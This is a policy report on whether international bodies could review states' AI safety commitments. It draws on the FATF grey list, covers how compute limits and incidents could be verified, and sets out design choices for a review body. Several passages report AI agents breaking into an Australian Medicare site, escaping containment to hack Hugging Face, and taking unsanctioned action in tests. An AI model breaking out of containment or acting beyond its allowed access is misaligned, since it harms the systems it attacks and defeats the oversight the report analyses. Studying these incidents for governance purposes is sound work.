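The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best evidence that a body without penalties of its own can change national law. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about forty members, mostly governments, and works with regional partners that extend its standards to some 200 countries and territories. It has no treaty, its forty standards are formally recommendations, and its members decide by consensus.

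Reviews by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) begin with a visit by assessors from other governments, who grade both the country's laws and how well they work. A country with poor grades usually has a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF agrees an action plan with its government, with a deadline for each item, and puts the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF updates the list three times a year. To get off it, a country must complete the plan, and assessors must visit to confirm that it has carried out the reforms.

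The grey list carries no fine, and the FATF does not ask its members to apply stricter checks to the countries on it. It does ask for such checks, and in some cases countermeasures, against the countries on its shorter blacklist (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar). The pressure on grey-listed countries comes mostly from banks, which already have a legal duty to assess the risk of their customers and can face very large fines for mistakes. A bank in New York or Frankfurt may ask customers from a grey-listed country for more paperwork, charge them more or close their accounts.

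The political scientist Julia Morse tested whether being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) leads countries to pass new laws, first in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and later in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). She studied the years after the FATF revised its listing process in 2010 and recorded when each country made terrorist financing a crime in the form the FATF required. She then used a statistical model to estimate how much listing changed the chance that a country without such a law would pass one in a given period. Listed countries passed the law sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Using interviews and case studies, Morse argues that the list works best on governments that depend on foreign banks.

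The comparison is limited because the FATF lists countries with weak laws, which have more room to improve than others. It also tells them exactly which law to pass to get off the list. But the listing often explains why a parliament suddenly took up a problem it had ignored for years, which weak laws do not explain.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimates how listing affects capital inflows, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because listed countries differ from others in many ways, Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method called the lasso to select control variables from a large set of economic and political variables.

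| Type of inflow | Estimated fall after grey-listing |
|---|---|
| All capital inflows | 7.6% of GDP |
| Foreign direct investment | 3.0% of GDP |
| Portfolio investment (shares and bonds) | 2.9% of GDP |
| Other investment, such as bank loans | 3.6% of GDP |

Kida and Paetzold estimated each of the three types separately, so the three figures add up to more than the total. For a country with a $100 billion economy, the total would mean $7.6 billion less coming in, which is a very large loss given that the list formally imposes no penalties.

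The figure is probably better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. A war or a banking scandal can frighten investors and also contribute to a listing, and no set of control variables captures everything investors know. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used international payment records in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016) and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. Some other researchers have found little effect. Even so, fear that the high figure might be right can be enough to persuade a government to reform.

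South Africa shows how the pressure works. Assessors published a critical report in October 2021. Parliament passed two laws in late 2022 to fix the gaps, hoping to avoid a listing, but the FATF put the country on the grey list in February 2023, with 22 actions to complete. South Africa completed them and left the list in October 2025. The country had its own reasons to act, since a judicial inquiry had just spent four years exposing how politicians and businessmen looted state companies, but the FATF added a deadline for each reform, which the inquiry had not done.

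Countries can pass new laws without reducing crime. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that only 9 per cent were effective at making company ownership transparent, which is very important for tracing hidden money. Some governments have used the new laws on terrorist financing to harass charities and opponents. Banks that avoid a whole country also cut off honest migrants who send money home.

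The lists are weakest against powerful states. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who owns companies, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in January 2021, but American police and banks had also lobbied for years, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the law. It is hard to imagine banks avoiding the United States if it were listed, since other countries fear the list because they could lose access to US dollars. North Korea and Iran, by contrast, have stayed on the blacklist because years of sanctions have left them little normal banking to lose.

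### When advice worked, and what AI has of it

The table compares the records on four conditions that seem to have helped.

| Review body | Specific request | Named deadline | Allies inside the state | Money or markets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–Korea panel | Yes, on the union law | Only for the panel's report | Moon's government and the unions | Fear of EU retaliation | Law amended before the report; three of four conventions ratified |
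| Montreal committee, Russia | Yes | Yes, though Russia missed the first | Some officials | Conditional aid | Production ended five years late |
| Kyoto enforcement branch, reporting faults | Yes | Yes | Technical ministries | Loss of carbon trading | Faults corrected within a year |
| Kyoto enforcement branch, Canada's target | Yes | Yes | Few in the government | A deduction Canada could escape | Withdrawal |
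| Paris committee | Only on missing documents | Yes | Varies | None tied to its findings | Many late plans, little visible influence |
| FATF grey list | Yes | Yes, item by item | Finance ministries and central banks | Banks and investors | Faster legislation, weaker effect on crime |

A handful of cases cannot show which condition matters most, and the successes tend to have several conditions at once. But Canada's withdrawal suggests that a clear request and a fixed date are not enough when the government disagrees with the aim and can leave with little consequence. Korea's case suggests that advice can matter even without much money attached if the government is already partly inclined to follow it.

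Reviewers could make specific requests about some AI commitments. For example, they could ask each of the six governments that signed the Paris call in November 2026 to open its whistleblower channel or publish its test results in the shared format. Requests about containment are harder to make specific, because governments have not agreed how a company should isolate a model during a test. Some scientists have proposed cutting frontier models off from outside networks, which is about as definite as closing a CFC factory.

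Almost all of these commitments lack deadlines, including the Paris call and the incident channel between the United States and China. Governments could add them with little difficulty, and the South African case suggests that setting a date for each item works better than setting one date for the whole commitment.

Domestic support for outside recommendations varies by country. Canada, France and Norway have officials and research institutes that would welcome a report recommending that ministers give them more staff. The US administration rejects global governance of AI, so an outside recommendation would need supporters in Congress, state governments or the companies. The European Commission faced a similar problem in Korea and waited for a friendlier president, which took more than four years from when its advisory group first asked it to act. In AI, a delay that long would span several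 generations of models.

A modest fund could pay for incident offices and test engineers in states without frontier developers, where the need is least urgent. The money could depend on a review body approving each state's plans, much as Global Environment Facility funding did for Russia. But no plausible grant would persuade the United States or China to hold back a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

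Above all, AI lacks a market that reacts to bad reviews. Banks respond to the FATF because the law already makes them responsible for their customers, and because they can usually do without a small country's business. Hospitals and software firms have no comparable duty to avoid AI from a country with a bad review, and they might have few good alternatives if that country were the United States. Insurers that cover damage by AI agents have a more direct interest in safety, but they would care more about how a particular developer tests its models than about its government's grade.

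## Whether a reviewer could establish the facts about AI

Scientists found the CFC-11 emissions that the Montreal Protocol's committee had missed by measuring the air. No comparable measurement would reveal that a company had skipped a safety test, so reviewers of AI commitments would have to get their facts from governments, companies and data centres. How hard that is depends on what a state has promised.

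### What reviewers would have to prove

AI commitments fall into three groups according to the evidence they require. Promises to pass a law or found an institute are the easiest to check, because documents usually show whether they were kept. To check a government's promise to open a confidential channel for AI whistleblowers by the end of 2027, reviewers need the law or decree that created it, the budget that pays for it and the name of the official in charge. They can also send the channel a message and see whether anyone replies.

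To check whether a government has kept a promise to make developers test models or report incidents, reviewers need evidence from inside companies. Suppose a government has promised that its companies will test every frontier model for dangerous cyber abilities before release. Besides a law requiring the tests, reviewers would need the test reports and records showing that the companies released the same versions they tested. Ideally, an independent evaluator could also repeat some of the tests. To check a promise about incident reporting, reviewers would compare the government's register with the companies' own logs.

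Promises to stay under a limit on training or deployment are the hardest to check, because reviewers have to show that something did not happen. Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations without permission. That is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The size of a training run is roughly:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

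An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them would take about 290 days to reach the limit at 40 per cent of capacity, or 116 days at full capacity. Reviewers who know only how many chips a state has can therefore rule out some breaches, but they need to know how the chips were used to rule out the rest.

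*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides this work into two tasks. First, reviewers would have to confirm that a state used its declared computing for the purpose it claims, and that any test results are genuine. Second, they would have to show that the state has no undeclared computing, whether in data centres they know about or in ones they don't.

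### Where the evidence would come from

Researchers have surveyed the possible sources of evidence several times since 2024 and broadly agree on which are ready.

| Source of evidence | What it can establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government or company claims about its chips, tests and incidents | In use now |
| Inspections | How many chips a site holds, and what its test records contain | Could begin at once if governments allowed access |
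| Chip tracking | Where new AI chips go after they leave the factory | Technically feasible, but no international register exists |
| Monitoring on or beside chips | How much work the chips did and, eventually, whether it matched the declaration | Mostly needs years of research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What employees know about tests, incidents or undeclared projects | Nearly ready |
| Intelligence shared by states | Signs of undeclared sites or activity | Available now, but hard for outsiders to confirm |

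Most existing oversight relies on what developers declare. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported computing figures, with no independent technical check. Some checks need no new technology. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long, for billing, and reviewers could compare those records with the customer's declaration.

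Inspections could start soon. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe visits in which inspectors count a data centre's chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that nobody has built yet. A trustworthy sensor might one day report a chip's rough location remotely, but until then inspectors have to enter the building. This supports sceptics of international review, because the method that is ready is also the one that governments are most likely to refuse.

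Tracking new AI chips is feasible because few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors at a few factories could record nearly every new AI chip.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI located about 15 per cent of the chips, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments with access to sales records and building permits would probably find many more.

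A low limit on computing requires reviewers to know about data centres much smaller than those satellites can reliably find. The threshold for reliable detection is about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At full capacity, a site of that size would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, but little more than a day to reach 10²⁴, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding smaller sites will become the weakest part of verification if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

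Devices in or beside the chips could eventually show what the chips computed without revealing the model to inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside the chip, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use, all of which still have unsolved technical problems. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the features inside the chip, and that wide adoption would take another four years. If work began today, reviewers could rely on them between 2032 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart, however, think that one version of a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips would take less than two years to design and test.

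Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that it was right 95 per cent of the time in tests on cooperative cloud systems. But if 50 out of 1,000 computing jobs were training runs, and the software misclassified 5 per cent of training runs and 5 per cent of other jobs, it would correctly flag about 48 training runs and wrongly flag about 48 other jobs. Half of its alarms would be false, so reviewers could use it to decide where to look, but not as proof of a breach.

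Reviewers could get information from people sooner than from sensors. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, and there are precedents for interviewing staff. Both methods could help with every group of commitments. For example, an engineer may know that her company skipped a test, or a civil servant may know that a new institute has no staff. But nobody can predict how many people would come forward, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence of compliance.

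National intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the consent of the state under review, but third parties find it hard to confirm what the agencies report. In February 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence on Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. A review body could use intelligence from national agencies to choose its questions, provided it confirmed the information independently before making a finding.

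### What national laws give reviewers to work with

National authorities mostly aren't collecting the evidence that would make reviewers' job much easier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills, up to 30 July 2026, of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Canada, India and Japan.

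They found 127 prohibitions on particular uses, abilities or outcomes of AI. Of these, 39 were absolute, and for 27 of those the drafters had named no way to detect a breach. Absolute bans tend to appear in criminal laws and ethics charters, which depend on someone complaining, while conditional bans more often belong to a system that already has a supervisor. A government could therefore truthfully tell a review body that it had banned something outright, even though nobody in the country was checking for breaches.

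The full set of 127 prohibitions is similar. Fifty-six per cent do not address detection at all. Most of the others either leave the regulated party to monitor itself or leave unclear who should do the monitoring. By the study's percentages, only about eight assign monitoring to an identified outsider, such as the police in Taiwan or a ministry buying software in Japan.

Testing rules are more common but seldom binding. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six of them in binding law. Only two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Self-assessment is the usual method, and most of the texts set no threshold for passing. Reviewers could therefore confirm that a company had run a test but could not tell whether the model had passed. Better drafting would solve only part of this problem, because the tests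 themselves are still immature.

No national AI safety institute in the sample has enforcement powers. Of the eleven jurisdictions with an evaluation body, only the EU has given its body, the AI Office, the power to act on its findings. An international reviewer would not need national institutes to punish anyone, but an institute that cannot require a company to hand over a model can pass on only what companies choose to show it.

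Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, although EU law covers France and Germany. Canada is one of the ten. It has since promised in the Paris call to strengthen incident reporting, so reviewers have a baseline for measuring its progress. Schwab and colleagues also found no binding duty to report near misses. Near misses can be informative. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

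The study covers texts rather than practice, and it leaves out defence and national security. Practice can be stricter than the text as well as laxer. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", even though it creates no legal duty, so a reviewer who read only the guidance would underestimate how strict Japan is in practice.

### Scoring countries from documents

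The same difficulty affects the most ambitious attempt so far to compare countries, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The World Internet Conference, which had earlier proposed regular reviews of AI commitments, published it in November. The report uses 22 indicators in six dimensions to assess how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI.

Its writers used public information available by 31 August 2026. For each indicator, they looked for arrangements that anyone could verify, such as a law, a standard or a named institution, and judged how established these were. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical safety, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The writers caution against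 reading the results as a ranking.

This method works well for checking promises to pass laws and found institutes, and it requires nothing from governments. It also identifies the same weak areas as the study of twenty jurisdictions. That agreement gives both some support, but both rely on published texts and could miss the same problems.

A score based on documents misses whatever governments do not publish. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gives the US government a voluntary first look at the most capable models. The threshold for which models qualify is classified, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI. An outside assessor can record that the order exists but cannot tell whether officials examined the models that mattered. The World Internet Conference's assessment also excludes military AI.

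Documents can also stay the same while the facts change. A score for Britain with a cut-off date of 31 August would have recorded a well-funded institute that tested the world's leading models before release. Within a month the institute was losing access to some of those models, though no British law or policy had changed.

### When access depends on consent

Evaluators can learn a lot when a company cooperates. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, and internal guidance on its safety work. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports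 that the institute has £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

But the institute has no legal right to see any model, and its access depends on the US government as well as the companies. When it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models in June, Britain asked for an exemption, and a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

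In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director went further, asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

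Anthropic appeared to comply. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1, but added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The loss of access was therefore partial. On 11 October the White House reversed its position, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), which cited The Telegraph.

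The September measure was a request, though some headlines called it a ban, and the companies could in principle have refused. After the order in June, they had reason to expect something stronger if they refused. The request was enough to interrupt the work of Britain's institute, even though Britain is a close American ally and the institute is skilled and expensive. An international body that also answered to China would be in a weaker position.

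Private evaluators face similar limits. METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models before release, also work by agreement with developers. Schwab and colleagues report that evaluators find their access inconsistent and get days rather than weeks to do the work.

Reviewers could instead use the American government's own test results, but these may not be made public. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A month later, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that it was unclear whether the department's testing unit could still publish its findings. If the results stay secret, a foreign reviewer has only the government's word that the tests took place.

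Baker and colleagues mention a partial remedy from arms control. A treaty can make refusing to cooperate a breach in itself, and other states can presume that a state that refuses is hiding something. That presumption might have been wrong in the British case, because the White House had a plausible security reason for the delay. But if a state had promised access within, say, thirty days of a model's completion, reviewers could establish from a few dated letters that it had missed the deadline, without seeing the model.

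### Whether review should wait for better verification

One could conclude that an AI review body is pointless until verification matures. Limits on dangerous training and deployment would probably reduce risk most, but nobody can yet check compliance with them confidently. A body that spent its first years confirming that AI safety institutes exist might reassure the public while the danger from training and deployment grew.

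In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was running a secret weapons programme. Other governments learned the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. They then strengthened inspections through the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared locations, in states that accept it. The agency could build on its trained staff and decades of experience, which a new body would not have.

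Supporters of starting now can also point out that much of the work needs no new technology. Reviewers could already ask Canada when it plans to introduce a duty to report incidents, or ask any of the governments behind the 27 bans who is responsible for detecting breaches. Officials could fix many of these gaps by redrafting a rule and assigning someone to watch for breaches.

The reply is only partly convincing for promises about what developers do. Reviewers can read the law, ask the regulator how many test reports it received and which ones it questioned, and interview the evaluators. This could produce solid findings in the EU, where the AI Office has legal powers over developers. Reviewers would need consent to examine models still inside American or Chinese laboratories, and they might find more often that they could not confirm compliance than that a country had complied.

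Ansari warns that chip production may not stay this concentrated for long, and that the opportunity this offers could be over by the time the missing devices are developed. Baker and colleagues want governments and companies to run pilot programmes so that the technology is ready when states need it. A review body could take part in those trials while it reviewed the easier commitments.

A review could still give false reassurance, and that risk depends largely on how reviewers write their reports. If they confirm that a country has opened its institute but have never seen inside its largest data centre, the first page of the report should state both facts.

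## Design choices for an AI review body, tested on one case

Reviewers can put such a warning on the first page only if they control their own reports. Governments decide whether reviewers have that control when they write the review body's rules, which also determine most of what makes the body strong or weak. They have to decide who may start a case, who appoints the reviewers, what evidence the reviewers may demand and how long each step may take. They also have to decide whether reports are published automatically, how members adopt a finding, what follows a finding and how a state can leave.

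### Who may start a case

The narrowest rule lets only an injured state complain. This keeps out trivial cases, but small countries seldom complain about large ones, as the trade record shows, and a state may not know it has been injured. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

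A wider rule lets any member complain, whether or not it was harmed, and lets the body's staff open cases themselves. Staff at the World Health Organization (WHO) have a similar power over disease outbreaks. They can act on press reports and tips, and the government concerned must send a first reply within 24 hours. On 1 January 2020, without needing a complaint from another country, WHO staff asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Chinese officials answered two days later, after the deadline.

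Staff who choose their own cases will have to defend their choices. The UN's scientific panel on AI made the Hugging Face break-in the subject of its first brief. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, asked why the panel had picked that incident and treated it as a problem of AI agents rather than of careless companies. A review body could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing a threshold and opening a case on every incident above it. It would then need more staff, who would spend much of their time on minor incidents.

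### Who appoints the reviewers

If every state must approve each reviewer, one state can block appointments until the body has no members, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's appeal court. The UN avoided this problem with its scientific panel. The secretary-general drew up a shortlist, and the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, appointed the forty experts.

The dispute over the experts' independence continued after that procedure. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four experts whose main job is at a large American technology company. Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI,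 recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel works and that richer countries strongly opposed this. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure.

The most detailed criticism is *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth) but had not published the amounts, any conditions or its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, goes further and alleges close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

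According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. This protects the experts from influence by UN officials, but not by employers or donors. A UN draft of the panel's terms (2025) required candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest at nomination and throughout their service. Disclosing conflicts to the UN does not necessarily make them public. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee check them.

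A body that judges states should follow the medicines agency on conflicts of interest. A scientist who owns shares in an AI company might bias a summary of research, but a reviewer with the same shares would be deciding a case about the company's home government. Tucker and colleagues also recommend rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding so that no donor pays for a particular report.

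Strict conflict-of-interest rules leave fewer people to choose from. Dignum herself sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, as her article discloses. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would exclude anyone who currently works for a government or company, or earns significant consulting fees from either, but not former employees. It would still admit up to three people with industry ties to each working group of 15 to 20. A review body could hear such people as witnesses instead.

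Under the same proposal, a council of forty states would approve the experts as a single slate by a two-thirds vote. No government could veto an individual reviewer, though fourteen together could reject the whole slate. The existing reviewers would therefore need to stay on until the council approved new ones.

### What evidence the body may demand

Reviewers with no right to evidence end up relying on developers for it. The UN panel based its brief about the Hugging Face break-in on disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel had warned in its preliminary report that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. But Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities relied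 heavily on evidence from developers, and they wanted it to explain how it corrected for this.

In their October article, Tucker and colleagues also objected that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had read human motives into the agents' text and so shifted the blame from the company to the model. This is only partly fair, because the panel described the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But a review body should take the warning seriously. It would have to establish who had a duty to prevent or report an incident, and an agent's apparent motives would be of little help with that.

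To judge whether a government reported an incident on time, reviewers need only a few dated records: the laboratory's alarm, its first message to its own government, and the notice the government sent abroad. Members could promise to make laboratories keep these records and to hand them over within three days.

Deeper searches are expensive. Information Age reported that OpenAI is using about 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of its own data for misbehaving agents. At that rate, a year of searching would cost over $180 million. A review body could not afford to repeat such a search, but it could check a sample. Even the narrow demand for dated records shows outsiders how well a laboratory monitors its systems, and some governments will refuse to join because of that.

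### Deadlines and the speed of AI

Models that took first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. The table compares this with the time limits for a trade dispute.

| Stage of a trade dispute | Time since the first request | Number of seven-week periods |
|---|---|---|
| Members adopt a ruling, without an appeal | 12 months | 7 |
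| Members adopt a ruling after an appeal | Up to 19 months | 12 |
| The winner can retaliate, if the loser uses every stage | Up to 39 months | 24 |

The comparison matters most for promises about a particular model, which the company will probably have replaced by the time of a ruling, though the old model can still cause harm. It matters less for a promise to pass a reporting law, which does not go out of date in seven weeks. The last column is not a forecast of how many models will take the lead, because some hold it much longer than the median.

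Scientific bodies are slow too. Oweke notes that the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each round of reports and its biodiversity counterpart takes three. The AI panel is much faster. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11 to 13 July, and the panel published its brief on 21 September, ten weeks after the attack ended. But the panel could build on METR's investigation, did not have to judge a government or wait for its reply, and released the text unedited. Its briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. A review body aiming for full findings in seven weeks would have to be faster still, while giving the accused government time to answer.

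Very short deadlines can produce notices with little information, because a government may know almost nothing after three days. EU cybersecurity law addresses this by requiring an organisation that suffers a serious incident to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. States could use the same approach for AI incidents.

### Interim recommendations

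Reviewers can also issue interim recommendations, which are advice given during an investigation to limit further harm, without deciding whether anyone has broken a commitment. For instance, after an AI agent enters a hospital's network, they might advise the laboratory to keep similar agents offline for two weeks. The government can follow the advice without admitting fault.

Under international aviation rules, air accident investigators can already recommend urgent precautions at any stage, and they normally send out a preliminary report within 30 days. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, investigators published a preliminary report within a month. A second 737 MAX still crashed in Ethiopia the following March, so prompt reporting does not guarantee that the right people will act in time.

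Because interim advice comes early, some of it will be wrong. It can still be worth giving if the precaution costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose keeping the agents offline for two weeks would cost the laboratory $4 million, and a break-in at a second hospital would cost $50 million. If the precaution would reliably prevent the second break-in, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that break-in exceeds 8 per cent. Reviewers would need far stronger evidence to find that a state had broken a commitment. To limit the damage from mistakes, interim advice could expire after 30 days unless reviewers renewed it.

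A quick ruling does not ensure that a powerful state will comply. On 3 March 1999, a day after Germany applied to it, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him the same day. Two years later the court ruled that such orders are legally binding.

### Publication and adoption

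A government that can block publication of a report will block the most critical ones. The Council of Europe's committee against torture normally needs a state's consent to publish, and Russia kept most of the committee's reports on it secret. An AI review body could instead publish each report automatically, for example two weeks after the government receives the draft, with the government's comments attached.

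The main drawback of publishing a report on a break-in is that it may help other attackers. Victims also sometimes want to keep a break-in quiet. After the Medicare breach, a senior Australian cybersecurity official planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A review body could publish the dates and its finding immediately, and withhold the technical details until the victim has fixed the weakness.

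Governments may also want to vote on a finding before it becomes official. At the UN's climate panel, they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which takes time and lets them bargain over the wording. Morse and colleagues suggest a quicker method for their AI panel. The experts' text would be the starting point, any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, and changing the text would require two-thirds of the votes (27 of 40).

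However, they would also require two-thirds of members to approve the finished report, so fourteen governments could block it. That may be acceptable for a scientific summary, which needs political support to have any influence. In a compliance case, the accused state could block the finding by persuading thirteen other members to vote with it. A review body would do better to let a finding stand unless 27 members vote to set it aside. Some governments will then stay out rather than risk a public finding they cannot block.

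### What follows a finding

When a government breaks a commitment because it lacks staff or money, the obvious first response is to help it. Help does little good when officials hid an incident on purpose, and it may even reward them. A public list of states with unfinished reforms puts more pressure on a government that hides incidents, but the money-laundering list works because banks act on it, and AI has no equivalent of those banks.

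Members could also withdraw something the group provides, but they would have to choose it carefully. If they stopped warning a state about AI incidents, its hospitals would be more exposed to attacks, and a successful attack there might spread. It would be safer to stop accepting the state's test results, which would force its developers to repeat their tests in every member country.

Members should agree on such measures in advance, so that they don't have to negotiate a penalty while the accused state is lobbying them. The first step should be mild, because a penalty set in advance may prove far too harsh for a minor breach, such as a notice that arrived a day late. Members can reserve referral to the UN Security Council for the gravest breaches by states without a veto.

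### Terms of exit

A government that expects a bad finding may withdraw before the body issues it, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol. Requiring a year's notice makes it harder to avoid a finding this way, provided that the body can finish its open cases and examine anything that happened while the state was a member.

When a country leaves the International Criminal Court, the court keeps its authority over the years of membership. The Philippines left in March 2019, while prosecutors were looking into killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. The rule allowed the case to continue until Philippine politics changed. Duterte left office, his family fell out with his successor, and in March 2025 the Philippine police arrested him and sent him to The Hague.

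Strict exit terms may also discourage states from joining. This is a serious drawback for an AI review body because the states it most needs are the least likely to join.

### One invented breach before three bodies

In this invented case, a country called Ardenia has promised other states that it will notify any country affected by a serious AI incident. It must do so within 72 hours after a laboratory on its territory learns of the incident. Unauthorised access to a hospital network counts as serious.

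- **Day 0:** During a test, an agent from an Ardenian laboratory enters the network of a hospital in Belmora, another member state. The hospital has to work on paper for a day. The laboratory's alarm goes off within an hour.
- **Day 1:** The laboratory tells Ardenia's AI office.
- **Day 3:** The notice to Belmora is due. Ardenia's ministers want more facts first and send nothing.
- **Day 9:** The hospital's security firm traces the break-in to the laboratory.
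- **Day 10:** Belmora asks Ardenia for an explanation and complains to the review body.

The next steps depend on the kind of body the members have created. The recommending panel below works at the pace of a fairly quick peer review. The binding tribunal follows World Trade Organization time limits and can authorise penalties. The fact-finding body publishes its findings without asking permission, and its members have already agreed to stop accepting test results from a state that ignores a finding.

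| Day | Recommending panel | Binding tribunal | Fact-finding body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Receives the complaint | Consultations begin | Opens a case and asks for the dated records |
| 13 | | | Ardenia's records are due |
| 17 | | | Advises the laboratory to keep similar agents offline, and warns hospitals in all member states |
| 24 | Sends questions to Ardenia | | |
| 40 | | | Publishes its finding that the notice was late |
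| 54 | Ardenia's answers are due | | Last day for members to set the finding aside |
| 70 | | Belmora can ask for judges | |
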